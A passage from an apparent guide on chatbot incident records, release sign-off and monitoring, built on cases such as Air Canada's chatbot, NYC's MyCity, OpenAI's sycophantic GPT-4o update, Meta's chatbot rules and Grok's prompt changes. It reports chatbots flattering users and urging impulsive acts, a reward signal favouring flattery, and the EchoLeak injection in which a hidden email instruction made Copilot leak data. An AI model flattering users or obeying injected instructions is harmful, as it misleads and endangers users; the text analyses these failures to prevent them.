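Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of C$1,630.36, applied for a partial refund on 17 November and spent much of the winter exchanging emails with the airline. On 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and wrote that Air Canada had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt and the airline still could not agree on a refund.

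British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* on 14 February 2024. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. He held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, a total of C$812.02.

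### MyCity

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions using information from more than 2,000 city web pages. In March 2024 Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, alluded to the Air Canada case on a panel and told the audience, "That can't happen to government."

The same month, the newsrooms The Markup and THE CITY asked the chatbot questions its users might ask and compared the answers with the law. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024), the chatbot said that businesses could take workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three answers were wrong, apart from rare exceptions for landlords.

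Mayor Eric Adams passed the story to the chatbot's team and left the service running. New text on the page told users to double-check its answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. Six weeks earlier, Rivers had refused to put much the same burden on Air Canada's customers, although that ruling had no force in New York. The chatbot contradicted the new warning when a reporter asked whether it could be used for professional business advice, and it answered yes. Days after the first story, Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* that it still gave false answers, including that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment and that a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten.

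The city later corrected some answers and apparently limited the questions that the chatbot would take. In March 2025 it widened the service again, adding content from 311, its general information line. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), published on 30 December, says that auditors then asked the chatbot twice whether a restaurant could put its rubbish five feet from the property line. It first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer. Changing "NYC" to "nyc" could also change the response. City staff had reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered and found that it had failed to answer 23.

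The technology office claimed an accuracy rate of more than 95 per cent, but it had counted only some of the questions. When the auditors counted all of them, the weekly rates for August 2025 were between 84.8 and 92.7 per cent. The office's August report also recorded no inconsistent answers, although the auditors had found one by asking the same question twice. An incident log may therefore have no entries for a type of failure only because nobody checked for it.

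The city dropped the chatbot while looking for budget savings. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of the new mayor's transition team had seen the newsrooms' stories and suggested cutting the chatbot as a possible saving. Mayor Zohran Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February 2026, 22 months after the first story, the city had taken it down.

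Users, customers or journalists exposed all five faults. This is weak evidence about how well companies monitor their own chatbots, because faults that staff find and quietly fix rarely reach a newspaper. But it is a strong reason to take outsiders' screenshots seriously. Moffatt's case took 15 months from the wrong answer to the ruling, and few people would pursue a claim of C$880 for that long.

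### An incident record for Air Canada

A good incident record lets someone who was not involved work out what happened, who else it may have affected and whether the repair worked. The first column of the table below lists nine fields that make this possible, and the other columns show the entries for the Air Canada case, based on the facts in the tribunal's decision.

| Field | What the public record contains | What it leaves unknown |
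|---|---|---|
| Detection: when, and by whom | The passenger's screenshot reached the airline on 5 February 2023, 86 days after the wrong answer | Whether an employee noticed earlier, for example when the refund application arrived on 17 November |
| Exact versions of the model and system prompt | Nothing | Whether the chatbot used a language model at all |
| Preserved conversation | Part of the answer, from the passenger's screenshot | The exact question, the rest of the conversation, and whether the airline kept a copy |
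| Severity | A financial loss, which the tribunal set at C$650.88 | How the airline rated it, if it did |
| People affected | One passenger | How many others received the same answer, and how many of them relied on it |
| Failed controls | The link to the correct policy did not stop the passenger from relying on the answer | Whether anyone compared the chatbot's answers with the airline's policies |
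| Cause | The answer contradicted the policy page | Why it did so |
| Correction | The airline noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot | Whether it made the update, when, and how it tested the new answer |
| Row of the hazard register to update | Nothing | Whether the airline had a hazard register |

The tribunal could decide who should pay without knowing how the chatbot worked. An airline employee who wanted to prevent the next case would have to fill in the third column. The most urgent missing information is the number of people affected. If the chatbot gave the same answer to every bereaved passenger for months, the airline might owe refunds to hundreds of people. It could find out how many by searching its stored conversations, as the hospital did after the clinic report.

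Staff should rate severity on the same scale as the hazard register so they can tell whether the register underestimated the hazard. They should also record both when the fault began and when someone noticed it, because the gap measures how well detection works. For Air Canada, the gap was at least 86 days. It may have been much longer, since nobody has published when the chatbot first gave the answer.

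A near miss should get the same record, but with the severity of the harm it could plausibly have caused instead of the harm that occurred. If Moffatt had followed the link before buying the tickets, the airline would have lost nothing, but the chatbot would have had the same fault.

The last field is easy to leave out because the incident may feel finished once the chatbot's answer is correct. But if the record never changes the register, the organisation keeps the same wrong prediction. At Air Canada, the register might list the hazard "Chatbot states a refund rule that differs from the published policy". The incident would then be a reason to raise that hazard's likelihood and to stop counting a link to the policy page as an adequate control.

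### Evidence to keep

Most of the unknowns in the Air Canada record concern evidence that only the airline or its supplier could have kept. Ezell and colleagues divide such evidence into three groups. They wrote about AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, but most of their advice also applies to a chatbot that searches documents and books appointments.

Activity logs record every input and output of each part of the system, with times. For the hospital's chatbot, these are the patient's messages, the system prompt, the pages the search retrieved, the model's draft, the filter's decision and the answer on the patient's screen. Keeping only the final conversation would not be enough, because if a dangerous answer got through, the staff would need the draft and the filter's decision to tell whether the filter missed it or never ran.

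System documentation covers the exact versions of the model and the whole system, settings such as randomness, and a log of changes. An investigator can use these to try to reproduce the fault and check whether a recent change introduced it. Because answers to the same question vary, the investigator should ask it many times and count the failures.

Information about tools covers what each tool could do, what the chatbot asked it to do, what it returned and any errors. Suppose a patient says that a hospital's chatbot confirmed an appointment that does not exist. The booking system's replies would show whether the model invented the confirmation or the system accepted the booking and then lost it.

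To protect users' privacy, Ezell and colleagues separate the incident report from the evidence behind it. The report can contain redacted extracts, the exact versions and a description of the tools, while the developer and deployer keep the complete logs for investigators who need them. They propose storing complete logs for an initial period and extending that period when an incident needs further investigation.

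The length of that period matters because a log may be deleted before anyone knows it is needed. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage rules. Under a 30-day rule, Air Canada would have deleted its log of the conversation on 11 December 2022, eight weeks before the screenshot arrived. Moffatt applied for a refund six days after the conversation, but only an employee who connected the application with the chatbot would have known to save the log.

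Some AI companies also agree to store nothing for approved customers, so the deployer has the only copy of the conversations. A hospital could reasonably want such an agreement to protect its patients. It would then have to keep the logs itself, under its own access rules, and make sure that any report or suspected near miss automatically stops the deletion of the related conversations.

### Looking for the cause

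Saying "the AI made a mistake" is like blaming the pilot for a plane crash, because it leaves the underlying causes unexplained. Ezell and colleagues suggest looking for three kinds of cause. System factors are features of the product that stay the same across conversations, such as its training, its system prompt or the code around the model. Contextual factors are specific to the situation, such as an ambiguous request, a broken tool or a false web page. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the system handled its task. It may have overlooked something, misunderstood it, chosen badly or carried out the choice wrongly. The term "cognitive error" describes behaviour and does not assume that the software thinks like a person.

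These categories give three possible explanations for the Air Canada chatbot's error, and the public evidence doesn't show which is correct. Someone may have written the wrong rule into a scripted answer or a system prompt (a system factor). The chatbot may have used an old page that still allowed claims after travel (a contextual factor). Or a language model may have been given the right page and still stated the rule incorrectly (a cognitive error). The airline could fix a script by editing one sentence, or an old page by deleting it and searching for others. A model that misstates correct policies would be far more worrying, because it might get the baggage rules wrong too.

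An incident can have more than one kind of cause, and the aim is to find every point where a repair would help. In the hospital's case, the outdated page was a contextual factor, and the lack of any program to delete such pages was a system factor. Repairing only the first would have removed that page, but another outdated page could have stayed up after the next closure.

Investigators can also get the cause wrong by trusting the system's own explanation. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can reveal a false assumption. But Ezell and colleagues caution that the written reasoning does not always match what produced the answer, so an investigator should treat it as a lead and test it.

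The framework has had little testing. The paper that proposes it applies it to EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Public information was enough to identify plausible causes of all three kinds, but not to establish why Copilot had obeyed the email. This supports the paper's case for keeping better evidence, but does not show that organisations that use the framework prevent more incidents.

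### How incidents reach the public databases

Air Canada's internal records are private, so other companies have to learn from what became public. Two large collections cover such cases. The nonprofit AI Incident Database has been online since November 2020, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how volunteers send the AI Incident Database news articles, and sometimes court filings, academic papers or social media posts. Human editors decide which submissions qualify and group the reports by incident. Microsoft's apology for Tay, for example, is one of the reports filed under the Tay incident. By the time of the study, the database held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 84 per cent of them from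 123 named contributors. Its contents therefore depend heavily on what those people happen to read.

The OECD's monitor is larger and mostly automatic. It takes clusters of articles from a news service, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues wrote. The software processes the news in four-day windows, so an article that appears a week later, such as one about a lawsuit, may create a second entry for the same event. The monitor can also record general stories about a type of harm as incidents.

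The monitor's entry on the airline, OECD's *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice*, correctly summarises the ruling and files the case under travel, consumers and economic harm, but it contains no model version, prompt or cause. The machine-written text also calls the chatbot "AI-powered" and attributes the loss to a malfunction of an AI system, although the tribunal noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. A count of AI failures based on this database would therefore include a case that may have involved only a badly written script.

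An event appears in either collection only if someone notices the harm, connects it with AI, has a record of it and tells someone who publishes it. An editor or a program must then pick up the story and decide that it fits the definition. Shocking chatbot answers to English-speaking users in rich countries easily meet these conditions. If a chatbot gives thousands of people slightly wrong advice on benefits and none of them finds out, the error may never be recorded.

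Hoffmann (2025) reaches similar conclusions in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* after sorting more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database. Because the database depends on journalism, it over-represents harms that attract attention or fit a current debate. Some harms, such as the effect of companion chatbots on people's relationships, also never take the form of a single event. Hoffmann still found the cases useful for working out how harm happens, which does not require a representative sample. A hospital can use them in the same way. For example, it could go through the Tessa case in a hazard workshop and ask whether it would notice if its own supplier added a new capability.

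### More harmful, or more widely used?

Trends in the databases are harder to use than individual cases. The number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and what share of the harm gets reported. Suppose the hospital's conversations double over a year, the chance of harm in each one falls by half, and a newspaper campaign doubles the share of harm that people report. The recorded count would double (2 × 0.5 × 2) even though the chance of harm in each conversation had halved.

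Mandatory reporting to authorities could improve the data, but Mengesha and colleagues argue that current and planned duties are too narrow to add many public records. They propose estimating harm separately from exposure, the number of opportunities for the harm to occur. The analyst first writes a precise question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods.

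The estimates come from direct measurement if possible, otherwise from a combination of partial sources, and failing that from experts. If the experts can't agree, or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst declines to give an estimate. The two trends together place the question in one of four categories:

| Category | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
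|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Urgent investigation and possibly new rules |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Close monitoring in case the safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Protection for the smaller group still exposed |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Continue the present approach |

A question counts as unclassifiable when there isn't enough evidence to determine a trend. Two of the paper's examples, cyberattacks and deepfake scams, are in this category, partly because nobody reports failed attacks.

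The main example concerns American users who seek support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The question is in how many of those conversations the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025. Estimates differ widely between news databases. A search of the AI Incident Database found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Because some entries describe many conversations, the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, with two entries accounting for almost all of the increase. In the OECD's monitor, matches rose from eight to 77. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

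The researchers then combined usage figures, surveys and data that OpenAI had published about ChatGPT. They estimated that the relevant conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and the harmful ones from 2.4 million to 4 million. On these estimates, the harmful share fell from 60 to 33 per cent, which puts the question in the "mitigating" category even though the number of harmful conversations grew by two-thirds. With rough allowances for error, their model gave that category a weight of 58.6 per cent, against 31.6 per cent for "unclassifiable" and 9.8 per cent for "escalating".

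The absolute figures deserve little trust because the researchers took the rate of bad answers from OpenAI's tests on "challenging" conversations, which were presumably harder than most, and applied it to every conversation on every company's chatbot. They argue that the trend is more reliable, because an error that stays the same in both years cancels out. If the true rate was a tenth of their estimate in both 2024 and 2025, it still fell by the same proportion. The argument fails if the error changed, which could easily have happened, since OpenAI's share of users shrank over the period and its improvements are not evidence that its competitors' chatbots improved. The conclusion that conversations became safer therefore rests largely on one company's tests of its own models.

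The separation of harm from exposure is still worth adopting, and a deployer can do it with much better data because it has its own conversation records. Each quarter, the hospital might count how often the chatbot offers a routine appointment in conversations that mention chest pain. Suppose staff find 13 cases in 2,600 of these conversations in one quarter, and 18 in 5,200 a year later. If they searched equally hard both times, the rate fell from 0.5 to 0.35 per cent, so the filter may have improved, although the hospital has five more patients to call.

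## Release sign-off after the failures of 2025

DPD blamed its swearing chatbot on a system update, and much larger companies had chatbot failures of their own in 2025. OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people, someone changed the instructions of xAI's chatbot without review, and reporters discovered what Meta's rules let its chatbots say to children. All three companies had a process for approving these decisions, but sign-off protects users only if the reviewers have the right evidence and are free to refuse.

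### From a proposed change to a rollback

Suppose patients find the hospital group's chatbot curt, so the team plans to add a line to the system prompt asking for warmer, more reassuring replies. The team also plans to move to the replacement model, because the provider is about to retire the current one.

The team starts by classifying the change, because the class determines which tests it needs and who must approve it. The hospital might use these classes:

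| Class | Example | Before it goes live |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | New opening hours on a page the chatbot already uses | The page's owner checks a few answers |
| Standard | A new set of documents about physiotherapy | Tests on that topic and a second person's approval |
| Major | A new model, an edited system prompt or a new function | Full tests, expert review, the safety lead's approval and a staged release |
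| Emergency | A rollback, or a block on one topic | One authorised person's approval, with a full review within two working days |

A change's class should depend on how much it could affect. The new line in the system prompt is only one sentence, but it could alter all 50,000 conversations a week, so it counts as major.

Engineers then run the required tests on the exact combination of model, prompt, documents and filters that patients will use. Testing the new model with the old prompt, and the new prompt with the old model, wouldn't show how the new model behaves with the new prompt. The tests include the 300 chest-pain messages and questions for each of the other rows in the hazard register.

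The team compares the results with limits the safety lead wrote down beforehand. One limit might be that the chatbot wrongly reassures the patient in at most 4 of 200 test conversations about symptoms that need a doctor. The old version did so in 3 and the new one in 9, so the change fails. Without a limit, somebody on the project would probably point out that chance alone produces a gap that large about one time in seven, and that patients like the new tone. Both points may be true, but with the limit in place they are reasons for the team to run a bigger test and hold the release until it has the result.

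Meanwhile, clinicians spend a few hours talking to the new version. They write down their impressions before they see the test results or each other's notes, so that good figures don't sway them. A nurse writes that the chatbot "agrees too easily". An engineer can turn this vague impression into a test by writing 100 conversations in which patients insist that a worrying symptom is nothing, and counting how often each version agrees.

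Whoever makes the release decision records the versions, the limits, the results, and every objection with the answer to it. After an incident, investigators can then see whether nobody had noticed the problem, which calls for better tests, or someone had raised it and been overruled, which calls for a change in who decides.

Suppose the team rewrites the line and the new version passes. It goes to 5 per cent of patients, who have about 2,500 conversations a week. If one conversation in 2,000 contains a dangerous answer, there is a 29 per cent chance that none appears in the first week and an 8 per cent chance that none appears in the first two. If one does appear, someone still has to find it, and reading all 2,500 conversations would take 125 hours a week. A staged release can therefore reveal faults that are common or that software can flag, but it often misses rare faults that software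 can't flag. It still limits the harm, because about one patient a week gets a dangerous answer, compared with 25 in a full release.

Before the release, the team also states what will trigger a rollback. A trigger might be that the chatbot offers a routine appointment to even one patient with chest pain, or that reports of wrong advice run at twice the usual rate for two days. The person on duty can then roll back the release without calling a meeting. This only works while the provider still runs the old model, so the hospital should switch to the new one well before the old one's shutdown date.

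### Who can stop a release

Under the British standards for health software, the clinical safety officer approves the safety documents before release. A chatbot needs someone with at least that much authority. At the hospital, the product manager could postpone a release but not overrule the safety lead. Only the medical director could overrule the safety lead, and had to do so in writing.

The safety lead should not belong to the product team, because a team whose success depends on usage has a reason to read ambiguous results as good news, which can sway a close decision even when everyone is honest. Drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an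 important measure for the company.

An independent reviewer has a separate manager, an appraisal that does not depend on launch dates, access to the raw results and the right to ask for more tests. Such reviewers may refuse too many releases, because they are blamed for harm but get no credit for useful launches. Requiring them to give written reasons by a deadline helps. Outside auditors are more independent, but they are rarely available when a team has to decide on a release due within days.

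Outsiders can find it hard to tell who has the power to block a release. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) lists three internal governance bodies by their initials (SAG, SSC and DSB) without explaining which has that power.

### How a flattering ChatGPT went live

OpenAI published its fullest account of the April 2025 failure, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

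The model was GPT-4o, then the default in ChatGPT. It had received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, engineers first train the model on examples of ideal answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves.

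For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer to a user's bad business plan scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs, and a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9:

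| Answer | Total with 80% primary, 20% thumbs | Total with 60% primary, 40% thumbs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Flattering | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Training favours the honest answer at the first weighting and the flattering one at the second, although the answers themselves are the same. OpenAI uses more signals than this example and has not published their weights. It also suspects that other parts of the update contributed to the flattery, including changes to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

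The update then went through OpenAI's usual review. The results looked good both in tests on fixed sets of questions and in an A/B test. In the A/B test, a small number of users got the new version, and staff compared their behaviour and ratings with those of other users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite four employees as saying that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

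Expert testers also talked to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", and some said the model "felt" slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users rather than ordinary ones, such as a person asking for an opinion on a business plan.

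Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told The New York Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a channel on the company's chat system to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, managers overruled a specific warning, which is worse than missing a vague one. A written record of staff objections would show which account is correct.

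OpenAI decided to launch because the users in the trial had liked the model, and later called this "the wrong call". The rest happened quickly:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete; chief executive Sam Altman announces better "intelligence and personality" |
| Saturday and Sunday | Staff watch usage and feedback, and by Sunday it is clear to them that something is wrong |
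| Late on Sunday 27 April | Engineers change the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | A full rollback begins and takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

OpenAI made its first correction three days after the release began, whereas in the Air Canada case 86 days passed before anyone sent in a screenshot. But OpenAI also expanded the release from a small trial to all users in about two days, so most of the monitoring took place after the update had reached hundreds of millions of people.

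The rollback also fixed less than it seemed to. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March that was itself too sycophantic. Altman partly acknowledged this when he complained about "the last couple of" updates. GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. Users had to wait until August for GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking.

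The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't simply be attributed to HH, which was live for less than a week, and ChatGPT may not have caused every crisis. They are still a reason to test a team's fallback version as carefully as the new one.

### Testers' impressions against users' clicks

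Expert testers were right about HH, but one case is not enough evidence to rank their judgment above user metrics. The case is famous because they were right, and OpenAI has not published how often testers disliked an update that then caused no trouble. If they find something "off" in every version, a rule that any doubt from them blocks a launch would block every launch.

The better argument against relying on the A/B test is that it measured the wrong thing, namely whether people who were being flattered liked the result. Testing ten times as many users would have produced the same result with more statistical confidence. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the same weakness in training, where a model can exploit quirks in its human evaluators to look preferable without giving better answers. Someone outside the conversations had to review them, and the testers were the only people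 in the process doing that.

A reasonable rule is that a tester's doubt delays the launch until somebody has turned it into a test. For HH, engineers could have given both versions a few hundred bad ideas and counted how often each praised them. After the launch, one user did roughly this by proposing a "soggy cereal cafe", which ChatGPT said had potential.

### What OpenAI has changed since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with hallucination, deception or personality as reasons to block a launch. It said it would block a launch based on testers' impressions even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to let some users try certain models early and to explain even subtle updates, including their known limitations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said it would weigh users' long-term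 satisfaction heavily when using their feedback.

The evidence is best for new tests. In October 2025 OpenAI published results for a ChatGPT update, together with new sets of test questions on mental health and unhealthy emotional dependence on the chatbot. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) had sections on hallucination, deceiving users, simulated conversations about mental health, and how the models perform in cases users had flagged. These topics are close to the problem of April 2025, though a model can avoid encouraging dependence and still praise a bad business plan.

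OpenAI also explains its updates much better now. It did not announce the April 2025 changes in advance, and it conceded that the release notes said too little about them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety document about an update to models only a month old, states which versions ChatGPT users get and which remain in other products. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) lists changes by date.

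It is harder to tell whether OpenAI now lets bad behaviour block a launch. For its GPT-6 Astra model, the company describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", meaning a model must pass before even OpenAI's own staff can use it. That goes further than what OpenAI promised. The most direct evidence would be a launch that OpenAI stopped because testers disliked the model's behaviour, but a company has little reason to publicise one.

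Some releases now also include early trials, but not necessarily for the promised reason. At the US government's request, OpenAI began with a small group of trusted partners for GPT-5.6 and continued testing before the wider release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classes the models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. The preview is little evidence of whether ordinary users now get a chance to complain about a new personality before everyone receives it.

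The commercial pressure behind the April decision also remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

### The rules that Meta approved

Meta's own rules permitted harmful chatbot responses, so its failure did not depend on a missing test. In August 2025 Reuters revealed the contents of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages that Meta's staff and contractors used when they built and trained its chatbots (Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). The rules let a chatbot "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and, with a disclaimer, produce false stories about real people. They also let it write a paragraph arguing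 that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved the rules. On paper, this is a stronger check than most companies have, because several of the approvers presumably did not answer to the product team. Meta later called the examples about children erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. If so, it had two conflicting sets of rules, and nobody who approved the longer one had noticed the conflict or insisted on a correction. The length may have contributed, since a lawyer asked to approve 200 pages will probably not examine every example.

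A tester who checked the chatbot's romantic reply to a child against the standards would have passed it, so better testing would have made little difference. The process needed a reader who would question the standards themselves, such as a child-protection specialist with a list of the examples that involve minors.

Meta removed the passages only after Reuters asked about them. It did not change other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to hand over the new version of the standards. Markey (2025), a US senator, wrote to Meta asking for a copy of the standards by 29 September and calling on the company to keep minors away from its chatbots until it could show that the chatbots were safe. The Decoder (2025) reported that Meta later changed its chatbots to block conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romance.

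### Grok's instructions

xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, and its chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed Grok's system prompt to make it give a specific answer on a political topic. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about entirely different subjects, such as business software.

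In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said the change was unauthorised and that someone had circumvented its existing review of prompt changes. It did not say who had done this or how. The Decoder (2025) pointed out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. Whatever the company did after that incident, one person could still change what Grok told the public.

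xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and to set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Less than eight weeks later, Grok failed again. According to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025), it praised Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hatred online.

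At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update to code that feeds into Grok brought back a set of old instructions. Engineers at xAI looked for the cause by removing instructions and watching what changed. Willison (2025) quotes the lines they identified, including an instruction not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct" and another to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. The second is dangerous on a site where some posts are hateful.

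Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the faulty update was live for 16 hours. xAI's staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, so at least three hours must have passed before the company disabled the chatbot. Round-the-clock monitoring helps less if the people on duty can't or don't switch the service off.

xAI has not claimed that anybody bypassed review in July. The update may well have gone through it. A reviewer who saw only the code, or only the published prompt, could have missed the old instructions, because they came together with the rest when the software assembled the text for the model. Reviewers need to see and test that assembled text.

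The controls also have to apply to a company's owner. Maginative quotes a 12 July post in which Musk wrote that he had "spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt". He may have been experimenting on a copy that no user saw. But if an owner can edit the live prompt, a rule that applies only to employees does not cover those edits.

The four failures need different repairs, and a company that copies the wrong one will spend money without becoming safer:

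| Failure | What went wrong | A repair that fits | A repair that would have missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April | The gate had no test for the problem | A sycophancy test, and a delay when testers have doubts | Stricter enforcement of the existing tests |
| Grok, May | Someone bypassed the gate | Software that rejects any prompt change without two approvals | A more thorough review form |
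| Grok, July | Old instructions returned through other code | Tests on the full text that reaches the model | Publication of the prompt file alone |
| Meta's rules, exposed in August | The gate approved the wrong thing | Specialists who question the rules | More tests of whether chatbots follow the rules |

### Advisers against ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025 Altman announced that adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, a feature OpenAI planned to launch that December. The company had debated such uses for years, and in 2021 it banned developers from using its models for adult content. In 2026 people objected to the feature before it launched, and OpenAI did not launch it.

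OpenAI briefed its council on well-being and AI about its planned adult mode in January 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* summarises Wall Street Journal reporting that all eight members warned against it. They argued that users could become emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, referring to users who had taken their own lives after becoming attached to ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* also reports that the company's age-detection system at one point mistook about 12 per cent of minors for adults.

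The council could advise but apparently not block, and OpenAI continued the work. In late March it shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to objections from staff, investors and advisors. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026) cites employees and investors, and adds that the company had difficulty training its models for the purpose. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that there was still no launch date in September.

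The advisers got the outcome they wanted, but the decision came two months after their warning and followed a revolt by investors, so it's impossible to say how much the advisers contributed. A hospital can't count on investors to object, so it should decide in advance which experts can block which kinds of release. For a feature aimed at adults, it could also set a limit on the share of minors who get access, and test the feature against that limit.

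Staff warnings sent by email can have no effect, because nobody has to answer an email before a project moves on. A sign-off form, by contrast, stays unsigned while an objection on it is open. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which employees worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing, though that dispute was about security in testing, not a chatbot's release.

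### The cost of waiting

Review also delays changes that make a chatbot safer. If the guesses in the hospital's hazard register are right, each year the chatbot tells 26 patients with a chest-pain emergency to wait, or one every two weeks. If a better filter would halve that number, every four weeks of delay means one more patient is wrongly told to wait.

The hospital can weigh the harm from delaying the new filter against the harm that testing would prevent. Delaying it for two weeks of tests leads to 0.5 misdirected patients on average. If the tests have a one in ten chance of catching a fault that would otherwise misdirect ten people, they prevent one misdirection on average and are worth the wait. If the chance is one in fifty, they prevent only 0.2, and the hospital should release the filter sooner and watch it closely. These figures are rough, but they at least focus the discussion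 on the right quantities.

If every release takes a month to approve, engineers will save up their changes and release them together, which makes it harder to find the one that caused a fault. After the April 2025 failure, OpenAI had to sort through several changes it had released together. Other engineers will look for a way around the approval process.

A fast-track process for emergencies avoids much of this. OpenAI used something like one when it changed GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday night and began the slower rollback the next day. But anyone who wants to avoid review can call a change urgent, and a political instruction added at 3:15 in the morning would have got through the same process. The hospital should therefore limit the process to a few actions that engineers have prepared and tested in advance, such as restoring the previous version, blocking a topic or switching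 the chatbot off. The software should alert a second person whenever someone uses the process. Someone else must still review a newly written prompt, however urgent, before patients see its effects.

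## User reports and review queues (2025)

An Air Canada passenger had to go to a tribunal, and a critic of Tessa had to post on Instagram, before their complaints about the chatbots got results. A good reporting system gets complaints to someone who can act on them without users having to be so persistent.

### From an email to a decision

On a Tuesday, a woman emails the hospital group to report that its chatbot has told her father to stop taking his blood thinner until he has a tooth out on Thursday. Stopping the medicine without a doctor's advice could cause a stroke.

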